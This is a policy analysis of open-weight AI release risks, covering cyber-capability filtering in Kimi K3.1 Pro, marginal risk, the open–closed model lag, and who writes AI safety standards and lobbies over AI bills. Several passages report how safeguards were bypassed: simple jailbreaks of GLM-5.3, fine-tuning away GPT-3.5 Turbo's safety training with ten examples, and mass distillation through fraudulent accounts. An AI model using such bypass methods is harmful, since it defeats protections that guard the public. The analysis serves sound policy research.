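The Code requires signers to choose safeguards that suit the way they release a model. Its examples include filtering the training data and holding back the weights at first, which work before anyone has a copy, unlike a filter on a server.

In October 2026, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, and from the practice tasks used in later training, while keeping general coding skills, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). In Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material included and 33.3% for Kimi K3.

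Without filtering, the new model would have gained about 57 percentage points over its predecessor. Filtering reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The effect was modest, probably because finding software flaws draws on the same skills as writing software. Filtering may work better for subjects that are easier to separate from a model's ordinary uses.

Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", a narrower aim than making the model harmless. By its own count, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, according to Constantin. The cuts therefore moved Kimi K3.1 Pro's score from above that of an existing open model to below it. Whether that is the right comparison depends on how much risk a release adds to what is already available.

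A large open-weight developer that filters its training data carefully still has to test the model, report on it and deal with incidents under EU rules. These extra duties apply to models with systemic risk, and the European Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to remove a model from that category, although they count towards meeting the duties.

In a staged release, the developer first offers the model only through its own service, where it can still monitor use, fix safeguards or withdraw the model. It publishes the weights later. Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro in its apps at once and promised the weights by 4 November, about twelve days later. Maier noted at the time in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) that, until then, "open-weight" described only an intention and outsiders could not check Moonshot's figures. A longer first stage would reveal more problems, but it would also delay the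 start-ups and researchers who need the weights.

Modular training is a newer idea, meant to keep a sensitive ability in a separate part of the model so that the developer can leave that part out of the public version. In his July statement, Amodei mentioned research on this by Anthropic and the company AE Studio, and said that such methods may be promising. If they work, a developer could publish a model that is useful for most purposes and offer the sensitive part, such as advanced virology, only to vetted users on its own servers, where it could monitor them.

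## Does the risk from open weights justify stricter demands on them?

Moonshot set a limited aim for Kimi K3.1 Pro, that it should not extend what public models can do in hacking. This aim rests on the assumption that the danger of a release depends on what people can already download. Those who want stricter rules for open weights usually compare publishing a model with keeping the same model behind a service instead.

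### The safety case

Supporters of stricter demands argue that a model with dangerous abilities carries more risk when its weights are public than when people can reach it only through a service. Once the weights are released, the developer can no longer recall the model, monitor its use or keep its safeguards in place.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes the risk of misuse from open-weight models with dangerous capabilities as "persistent and irreversible" in its July 2026 paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

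A fair amount of evidence suggests that open models' safeguards are weak. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in June 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it never refused in ten tasks that asked it to build working exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). It also answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models did. CAISI tried only prompting, so someone who retrained the model could probably get further.

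Z.ai added more protection to the next version, GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that Anthropic's researchers got past this protection between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, which failed against Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and chose the comparison, but CAISI's results for the earlier version support the same conclusion.

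The conclusion applies only when comparing two ways of releasing the same model. In practice, the best closed models are more capable than the best open ones, and a stronger model with safeguards that can be bypassed could be more dangerous than a weaker one with none. The argument also doesn't apply to models that can't do anything dangerous. Amodei calls open models of that kind "a public good".

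### The open-source case

Supporters of open weights point out that outsiders can inspect a public model and find its flaws. AISI agrees that some safety research, including some of its own, requires access to the weights, though the resulting fixes won't reach every copy of the model.

A second benefit of open weights is affordable cyber defence. Stout's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that a $200-a-month subscription cannot protect billions of devices, and that local open models may be the only affordable way to detect phishing or review logs on that scale. Z.ai made a similar argument when it launched GLM-5.3, saying that small security teams and open-source programmers should also have advanced defensive tools, according to Baptista and Chen.

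Open weights also spread power. Gomes cites research that found only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those have the specialised chips AI needs. A health ministry elsewhere can't train an advanced model, but it may be able to download a small one and adapt it. The supplier can't later change that copy or switch it off.

All of this is consistent with the safety argument, since the same release can help both a hospital's security team and the gang attacking the hospital. The two sides of the debate therefore need some way to compare the gains with the harm.

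### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues made it central to the debate in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They asked anyone warning of a danger to name the threat and describe the risk and defences that would exist without open models. That person should then show what risk open models add, consider how easily society could defend against it, and state their assumptions. When they applied this test to the research of the time, they found most of it too incomplete to show how much risk open models added.

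A rough formula shows what the answer depends on:

added harm = months gained × (harm from misuse per month − harm prevented per month)

"Months gained" is how many months earlier an ability becomes freely available because of this release. Suppose that each month, misuse of a model would cause €30 million of harm and defenders using it would prevent €10 million (both numbers are invented). If another developer would have published an equally capable model three months later, the release adds €60 million of harm. If nobody else would have done so for two years, it adds €480 million. If defenders would prevent more harm than misuse causes, the result is negative and delaying the release does harm.

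The formula works badly for rare catastrophes, where a monthly average means little. It also doesn't define what counts as already available. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers can already find many of the software bugs that the most advanced models find. That lowers the marginal risk from skilled attackers, but not necessarily from people who lack those skills and could now hand the work to a model.

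A more awkward problem is that the baseline moves. If each developer publishes a model only slightly more capable than the last public one, every release passes the test, and after ten releases the public models can do things no regulator would have allowed in one step. The EU Code's strict conditions for reference models partly prevent this. A regulator could also measure each release against a fixed level of danger.

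### How far behind are open models?

The gap between open and closed models affects how long defenders have to prepare. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by counting the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as high as an open model to when the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. It still led the open models on 3 December, and the lag had grown to 93 days.

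Other estimates use different tests. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an Epoch index that covers only hacking. Mozilla, which campaigns for openness, uses the length of the tasks models can complete in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares results on 17 benchmarks, eight of which keep their questions private.

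| Source | What it measures | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General ability | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
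| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

The larger gap on private tests suggests that public tests overstate open models' abilities, perhaps because developers have trained the models on similar questions. CAISI saw a similar discrepancy with GLM-5.2. Z.ai placed the model's coding between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on a private software test it scored well below the older Opus 4.6. Every estimate also leaves out models the labs have not released, so the true gap is probably larger.

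AISI tested hacking with 70 short tasks and a set of simulated networks. GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months before it, and on the networks it matched one released nearly seven months before it. In 2025 the gap had mostly been six to ten months. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to improve their performance.

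Attacking one of the simulated networks takes 32 steps, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average. Kimi K3, released a month later, reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, according to UK AISI and CAISI. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing, while the leading models did so for 20 flaws on average.

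Open models have since improved a lot. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, matched an Anthropic model from June on three new networks with better security. AISI concludes that the gap between open and closed models has broadly held while the abilities available to everyone have grown. Success on the 32-step network suggests that small organisations with poor security are at risk, but it doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected bank, because the network had no active defenders and a deliberately planted way in.

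A lag of about half a year gives defenders time to use closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers get similar models without safeguards. But for the marginal risk of a single release, its lead over other open models matters more. In Raschka's figures, the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed leaders, about three months further back than Kimi K3.1 Pro. So publishing Ergo added little general ability to what people could already download.

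### What closed models already leak

Closed models are a weaker barrier than the safety case can make them seem. Stout cites Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese labs, including Moonshot, collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The labs could use such exchanges to train their own models, a practice called distillation. When they publish the resulting models, part of the risk comes from the closed lab's poor account checks. Stout would therefore start by making closed labs secure their own services.

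Users can sometimes undo a closed model's safeguards too. Gomes describes a 2024 experiment in which Qi and colleagues retrained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's own service. They undid its safety training with as few as ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20.

Criminals have also used closed models directly. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe cites Anthropic's own reports of hackers and spies using Claude to carry out attacks. But Anthropic could write those reports because it could see what the attackers were doing. Saxe worries that a gang running an open model privately could get help with a whole series of tasks, from breaking into a victim's network to spreading across it, with nobody watching.

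Cost may matter almost as much as capability. AISI estimates that a long attempt on a simulated network cost, at list prices, about $85 with the closed Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, a weaker open model. An attacker who can try thousands of targets may not need the best model.

A hosted service makes misuse harder and gives the company a chance to catch it, but it doesn't stop everyone. The difference from open weights is real, though smaller than it would be if the hosted service's safeguards were perfect.

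### Does attack or defence gain more?

In hacking, capable models help both attackers and defenders, because the skill used to find a flaw and exploit it can also be used to find it and fix it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, the first model able to build sophisticated exploits on its own, and they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, whose staff used GLM-5.2 to defend the company, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI finds this overstated. He says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

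An experiment at Epoch AI supports Papadatos's point about speed. When a software company publishes a fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw, then exploit that flaw against users who haven't yet received the update. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that GLM-5.3 could build such exploits on its own for six recent Firefox releases, for about $1,000 of computing each.

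This result also shows the limits of delaying a release. Defenders can use the extra time to fix old flaws, but each new fix gives attackers a chance to exploit systems that haven't installed it yet, and only faster updates would reduce that risk. Companies that update their software within hours may be better off once everyone has strong models. Hospitals and small businesses with old equipment probably won't be, at least for some years. Most of the evidence comes from tests rather than actual attacks, so it is hard to say how large either effect will be.

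Biology looks worse for defenders because nobody can patch the human body the way a software company can send a fix to every user. Amodei compares biological defence to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that produced Covid-19 vaccines unusually fast but still needed a large operation to make and deliver them. If a model could help someone make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, giving the same model to vaccine researchers would not cancel out the danger.

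It is much less certain whether any open model comes close to this. CAISI's biological test checks whether a model answers and how much detail it gives, not whether the answer is correct or whether a novice could act on it. A full but wrong answer would count as a safeguard failure even if it helped nobody. The argument for caution in biology therefore depends mainly on how bad the worst case would be, and less on measurements of what open models can do now.

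### Would restriction push people to less accountable suppliers?

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes argues that restrictions could undermine safety even if open weights are risky. He expects people who lose access to open models to keep using AI by turning to unapproved tools, becoming dependent on foreign cloud companies, or moving to suppliers outside Western rules. This would weaken oversight unless governments offered an alternative, such as subsidised access to monitored services.

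His evidence is mostly about other kinds of restriction. He cites the smuggling of at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips despite American export controls, and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% knew or suspected that employees were using public AI tools their organisations had prohibited. These cases show that people evade rules when they badly want something, but neither shows what happens when a developer holds back a model. The first concerns hardware, and the employees in the second may well have been using closed models.

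Gomes's argument also depends on people having another model to switch to. For ordinary work they do, and anyone who ignored an American ban on Chinese models could still download them. Amodei similarly says that a ban on business use would not stop criminals. But if a developer holds back what would be the first public model with some dangerous ability, people have no equivalent to switch to until another developer publishes one. The argument is therefore much stronger against broad restrictions in one country than against narrow ones on the most capable models.

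The other suppliers would not necessarily be careless. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety work and gave selected security partners access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The model's safeguards turned out to be weak, but a developer that accepts a short delay when no law requires it might accept a longer one under an international agreement.

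Gomes also uses the GPT-3.5 experiment to argue that restricting open weights misses the real problem, since retraining can undo the safeguards of closed models too. However, a company that offers retraining can inspect the training examples, test the retrained model and close the customer's account, and it can't do any of this when someone retrains a model on their own computer. His argument is a good reason to regulate retraining services, but it doesn't justify treating open and closed models alike.

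### What to demand, and from which models

The case for stricter demands gets stronger as a release adds more dangerous ability to what is already public.

| What the weights would add | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| No dangerous ability beyond that of existing public models | A brief test to confirm this, then no stricter duties than for a closed model |
| Clearly better hacking than any public model | Outside tests with the safeguards removed, and a staged release that starts with defenders |
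| Serious help with a biological weapon that could kill many people | No publication of that ability |

Most smaller developers would fall in the first row, because they adapt existing models or train modest ones. Making them log queries or screen users would cost them a lot and barely hinder criminals, who can download a stronger model elsewhere. The test should still measure abilities as well as computing power, since a small model trained for one dangerous purpose could be an exception. Regulators should also check the first row against a fixed limit so that the baseline doesn't gradually rise.

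There is good evidence that models are capable at hacking, but it is unclear whether they help attackers or defenders more, which favours delaying open releases over banning them. A two-week delay is probably too short for a hospital to replace old software, but large defenders will often have used a closed model of similar strength for months. The delay would do the most good if the first users included the small security teams that Z.ai mentioned as well as big companies.

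The evidence for the biological limit is weaker, but the harm would be far greater and impossible to undo. A developer could still publish a version without the dangerous ability, as long as testers could not easily retrain the model to restore it. A closed model with the same ability would also need strict controls, because people often get around them.

These demands would achieve much less if they applied in only one country. An American rule against releasing the weights of any model as strong as Ergo would have kept Amazon's weights private in December, but Kimi K3.1 Pro, the stronger model overall, had already been available to everyone for almost a month.

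## Who writes AI safety standards, and who is left out?

Any rule about dangerous models leaves details to settle, such as which tests count and how much risk is acceptable. Legislators rarely settle these themselves. Much of the work falls to an industry association, a US government testing body, a group of experts chosen by the EU, and a committee of European standards bodies. The leading labs have much more say in some of these groups than in others.

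### The Frontier Model Forum

The labs share information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, which also publishes safety guidance. Its members are all large companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). According to the Forum's *Membership*, a member must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. It must also publish guidelines for managing their risks, have a review process that can delay or suspend a release, support safety research and help fund the Forum for at least three years.

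The capability requirement is less strict than it sounds. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. The best open models are about three to ten months behind the best closed ones, so a company like Moonshot would probably qualify, while a university with a modest model would not. Still, the Forum's *Publications* lists no announcement of a new member since Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, so either the Forum turned applicants away or nobody suitable applied.

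Members' fees pay for the Frontier Model Forum, which had revenue of $3 million in the 2025 financial year, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). If the six members split that equally, each would pay $500,000, a negligible sum for Google but a tenth of the revenue of a start-up earning $5 million. Each member has one executive on the board, and most of these executives work on policy or public affairs.

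By the end of July 2026 the Forum had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, on subjects such as biosafety thresholds and outside testing. It says it does not lobby, but it has sent five comments to US government bodies, two on draft guidance or standards and three in response to requests for information. Outside experts attend some of its meetings on biosafety, but on other subjects the people most affected are missing. For example, one brief covers distillation, which Anthropic accuses three Chinese labs of doing, but no Chinese company is a member of the Forum.

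Since March 2025, members have also had an agreement to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities that outsiders may not learn about. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that very few details of how this works are public. A small company that hosts open models might hear about a new attack later than the six members.

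The Forum's six members are all large companies, but the Forum doesn't exclude open-weight developers as such. Every member except Anthropic has published the weights of at least one model.

### Testing in the United States

CAISI, the US government's testing body, began as the AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their new models before and after release. The agreements also gave these two leading labs an early working relationship with the people who design the government's tests. CAISI can test an open-weight model without an agreement because it can download the weights, so the developer can receive a bad result without having discussed the test.

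In July 2026 the government was also negotiating directly with AI companies over voluntary standards for releasing advanced models, according to Stan (2026) in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*. By mid-October the White House and some of the leading companies had released a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls it a path towards self-regulation and in many ways a positive step.

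A plan by the three leading labs would give them much more control over safety standards. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the labs hope to launch the authority by early 2027, without government oversight. It would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The labs modeled it on FINRA, the self-regulator for American brokerage firms, but FINRA answers to the federal securities regulator. The labs had wanted federal oversight too, until a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

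Nobody has yet set out how this authority would enforce its standards. If cloud companies or large customers required its certificate, three labs would have a say over who could sell to them.

### The Code of Practice

The chairs of the groups that drafted the EU's Code of Practice included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake and various academics. No company wrote the code. The Commission received 430 submissions, and almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part, according to *Bias baked in* (2025), a study by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. These totals don't separate small companies or open-source groups from the rest.

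Providers of general-purpose models also had workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs that other participants could not attend. Corporate Europe Observatory expected most of the real work to happen there. Digital Watch's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* reports that Corporate Europe Observatory and another campaign group, LobbyControl, later investigated the drafting and concluded that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI had privileged access.

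There is a reasonable case for separate meetings, since providers have to carry out the duties and may not want to discuss security weaknesses in front of hundreds of people. The arrangement also didn't favour closed models over open ones, because a company that publishes weights can be a provider too. But a start-up that only adapts someone else's model would probably not have counted as a provider. It could send in comments but would not have heard what the providers told the chairs.

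### Committee 21

Joint Technical Committee 21 drafts the harmonised standards for the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems. Two private European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set it up in 2021. Experts write the drafts in working groups, and national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR, vote on them.

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the experts, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other websites and found 143 people who said they took part or whom others described as taking part.

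| Who they work for | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

The headline figure of 55% for business combines the first two rows. The study acknowledges that its list is incomplete, and the Commission put the real number of experts at more than 200. According to the study, there is no reason to think that some kinds of expert are more likely than others to mention the committee online. This is doubtful, since a consultant who sells advice on the AI Act has an obvious reason to advertise the work that a civil servant lacks. The figures also don't show how many of the companies are small or publish open models.

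The European Commission gave a different account in February 2026, when it replied to Corporate Europe Observatory's complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The Commission had no official statistics, but it cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. Outsiders can't check the results because they are on a platform that requires a login.

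The two counts may conflict less than they seem to. If many of the independents are consultants, most of the difference comes from how each count classifies them. Moving consultancies out of the business group in Corporate Europe Observatory's figures would lower the business share from 55% to 38%. Neither count shows whom a consultant works for, and the committee's experts do not have to disclose it publicly.

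Most of the companies involved are not leading labs. The study found four current employees each from Microsoft, IBM and Huawei, two from Amazon and at least one from Google. It names nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic. More than half of the company representatives work for European firms. This is decent evidence that large technology companies are well represented on the committee, but it does little to show that the leading labs control it.

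Headcounts can also understate a large company's influence. A multinational can join the national standards body of every country where it has an office. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. A former employee of the European consumer organisation BEUC described something similar. Microsoft staff regularly led at least three national delegations, although the head of a delegation must present the position that the national body agreed.

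National committees are no more balanced. In the study, industry held more than half of the places on the French, British and Dutch committees. Civil society held 4% of the places in France and two of 89 in Britain.

### What a seat costs

Anyone with a relevant interest can usually apply to a national standards body, so few people are formally excluded from Committee 21. The obstacles are mostly time and money. Companies pay a membership fee to the national body, and experts typically cover their own travel and hotels. Natalia Giorgi, who represents the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), told Corporate Europe Observatory that gathering her members' comments while taking part in meetings was a full-time job. An expert from another non-profit waited nine months to get access to the documents.

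The committee also bases part of its work on standards from ISO and IEC, the worldwide standards bodies, and people who want to influence those have to attend a second set of meetings. Few organisations can keep all this up. An officer of one national AI committee said that about twenty people really followed the work, and that at most five wrote the standards.

A small company may have good reason not to take part in a standards committee. Suppose, using invented numbers, that following the committee takes a fifth of an engineer's time, worth €20,000 a year, and that travel and fees add €10,000. By attending, a start-up could get a requirement changed, saving itself and 99 similar start-ups €5,000 a year each. The group would save €500,000, but the start-up that attended would lose €25,000. Each start-up would do better if another one attended, so probably none would. A large company that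 would save €500,000 by itself from the same change would send someone.

An association can solve this problem by sharing the cost. EU law gives organisations representing small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment a right to take part in standard-setting. They have no vote, but they get public money. According to the European Commission, Small Business Standards received an average of €1.65 million a year and the European Trade Union Confederation €366,000, for all their work on standards, not just AI. Small Business Standards also leads the working group on risk management and quality management, so small companies have a voice in some of the most important drafts.

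Open-source developers are not one of the four interests. Some are small businesses, and Small Business Standards may represent them, but no organisation with a guaranteed place represents a volunteer group that publishes a model.

### Who can read the drafts, and the finished standard?

People who don't attend the committee's meetings have trouble following its work. ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) says that all ongoing projects are confidential and refers readers to their national standards body for details. The committee's code of conduct also forbids participants from revealing who else attended. When a draft is complete, CEN and CENELEC hold a public enquiry in which anyone can comment through a national body. By then the experts have agreed on the structure and may be reluctant to reopen it.

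Standards bodies usually also sell the finished text, so a company could have to pay to learn the easiest way to comply with a law. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, challenged this after the European Commission refused to give them four harmonised standards, including some on toy safety. The EU's General Court sided with the Commission in 2021, but the Court of Justice overturned that judgment on 5 March 2024, in case C-588/21 P.

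The Court reasoned that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that people must have free access to the law. It found that the public interest in disclosing the four standards outweighed the standards bodies' commercial interests. The European Commission accepts that it must now disclose any standard that forms part of EU law, which should include EN 18286, on AI quality management. A small developer can therefore ask to read it without paying, but the ruling doesn't give anyone a general right to republish it.

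The judgment helps much less with access to drafts. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) notes that the Court took no position on access to agendas, minutes or lists of participants. The Commission argues that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, and that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

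Anjinho closed the case in November 2026. In the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission properly reviews the standards before approving them. She also encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness. A small company that missed the meetings can therefore read the finished standard but still has no right to see how the committee arrived at it.

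### The case for letting companies write

The Commission defends industry's large role by arguing that companies hold much of the knowledge needed to turn legal requirements into technical specifications. Companies are also the main users of the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory wanted rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that such rules would bar every company that provides AI systems and exclude much of the expertise.

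This is a good argument against excluding companies, probably even more so for the most advanced models, which few outsiders have been able to study closely. It is a less convincing argument for secrecy, because experts could contribute just as much knowledge if the public knew who employed them.

Supporters can also point out that open-weight development has powerful representatives. Meta belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, sits on the British AI committee, and was among the companies said to have privileged access to the drafting of the Code. It would presumably object to a rule that made publishing weights impossible, but it has less reason to object to one that only made publishing them expensive, because it can afford audits and lawyers that a university can't.

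### Does influence show in the text?

A company can spend years on a standard and still not get what it wants. When the European committee was working on quality management, large American companies pushed for it to adopt an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, according to an expert who sat on both the European and the international committee. A Microsoft employee had edited that standard and was also the editor of the European project. But the European Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable, partly because it covers risks to the organisation, whereas the AI Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights.

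The companies did not get the text they wanted, but the dispute delayed the work by more than a year. The delay may have hurt smaller companies more, if they were waiting to learn from the standard how to comply.

Corporate Europe Observatory's main accusation is that large technology companies want light standards that are hard to enforce. This also fits poorly with the idea that leading companies write rules to burden their rivals, because such standards would be cheap for small developers too. The people who lost out would mainly be those the AI Act is meant to protect.

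Even a light standard can favour its authors if it matches what they already do. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, says drafting often begins with an empty page and an open call for contributions. Companies that already have an internal policy can submit it, and the closer the standard comes to that policy, the less they have to change. Something similar may have happened with the Code, which commits signers to having a safety framework like those several Forum members already had.

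The Code also shows how little we can infer from access alone. Meta had more access than almost any small developer and still didn't sign, while the rules on protecting weights from theft turned out to suit open-weight developers rather well. To show that a text favours the companies that helped write it, someone would have to trace a requirement to the company that proposed it, then compare how hard it is for that company and for others to meet. Outsiders can't trace Committee 21's requirements to particular companies while the drafts and minutes remain confidential.

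## Are the leading labs seeking rules that protect their position?

Lobbying over bills is better documented than the drafting of technical standards. Companies write to legislators, endorse some bills and oppose others, and drafts occasionally leak. This makes it possible to compare what the leading labs asked for with what a company would ask for if it mainly wanted protection from rivals.

### Capture, bootleggers and Baptists

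The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally get the regulation they want, and that the rules work mainly for their benefit. A government can keep newcomers out of a market, hold back substitute products or support prices. A few companies that stand to gain a lot will pay for lobbyists, while millions of customers who each lose a little won't organise against it. Politicians need votes and money, so they tend to help the companies.

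Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits because trucks were taking their freight. He found that limits were higher where farmers owned many trucks, and where railways carried goods over long distances and so had less to fear from trucks. Both results fit the theory. But limits were also higher where roads were better, which suggests that legislators cared about road damage too.

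Bruce Yandle, another economist, explained in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) why such rules often have respectable supporters. His example was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the United States. Baptists supported the ban on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because it closed their legal competitors for a day. A politician could please both groups while citing only the Baptists' moral argument. The theory can apply even if the Baptists are sincere and right about alcohol.

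The investor Marc Andreessen applied the idea of "Baptists and bootleggers" to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). His Baptists are people who truly fear AI, and his bootleggers are chief executives who would profit if the government approved a few suppliers and protected them from start-ups and open source. In a 2024 op-ed, his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, complained that none of the 22 members of a new federal AI safety board represented a start-up. The firm argued that the true purpose of AI regulation was to suppress open-source innovation and deter competitors, and recalled that Microsoft's leaders once questioned the security of Linux, a free rival to Windows.

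In October 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture. JD Vance, the US vice-president, told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that when a massive incumbent asks for safety rules, officials should ask whom the rules would benefit. The Dallas Express reported that Gail Slater, then the Justice Department's antitrust chief, warned that premature regulation can exclude start-ups and entrench companies that can afford to comply.

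Scholars also worry about regulatory capture, though not always the same kind. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen described companies gaining influence by setting the agenda, and 13 by direct advocacy. But they mainly feared that capture would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that favoured some goals over others. Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) warns specifically about the capture of safety regulation.

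Critics can argue that the leading labs are seeking protective rules without alleging a conspiracy. The labs know more about advanced models than any regulator does, so officials depend on them to describe the dangers and suggest tests, and the labs can afford whatever tests result. They also have allies in safety groups, which few people suspect of greed. A rule could exempt every start-up and still protect the leaders. Andreessen Horowitz predicts that regulatory requirements will start to apply just when an open model becomes a competitive threat. According to the theory of raising rivals' costs, that is also when the leaders would have the most to gain from them.

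### What the labs backed and fought

We would expect the leading labs to support costly rules that also apply to the companies just behind them if they mainly wanted to burden rivals, and to oppose such rules or ask for weaker ones if they mainly wanted to save money.

| Proposal | Who backed it | Who fought or criticised it | Whom it would bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, 2024; the governor vetoed it) | Safety groups and Elon Musk; Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz | Mainly developers that spend over $100 million training a model |
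| SB 53 (California, 2025; now law) | Safety groups, Anthropic | Technology trade groups; OpenAI wanted other ways to comply | Developers that train with over 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million |
| RAISE Act (New York, 2025; now law) | Safety groups; Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the final version | Andreessen Horowitz and trade groups; Anthropic criticised an early version | Large developers of the most advanced models |
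| Massachusetts Senate proposal (2026; pending) | Anthropic | Google and OpenAI; OpenAI endorsed a weaker version | Large developers of the most capable models |
| FRONTIER Act (US Congress, July 2026; pending) | Sponsors from both parties; safety advocates prefer it to Anthropic's draft | Anthropic circulated a different text | Developers of frontier models |
| Anthropic's draft bill (leaked October 2026) | Anthropic | Safety advocates | Developers of frontier models |
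| Antitrust exemption bill (US Congress, July 2026; pending) | Google and several safety groups | Federal officials criticised the labs' request for a broader exemption | Nobody; it would remove some legal risks |

OpenAI's record looks more like an effort to save money. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate that the government should license the most capable models. A month later Billy Perrigo of *Time* reported in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* that the company had privately asked European officials to loosen the AI Act. OpenAI then opposed California's SB 1047. When the state considered the milder SB 53, the company asked the governor to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or made a similar commitment to the federal government.

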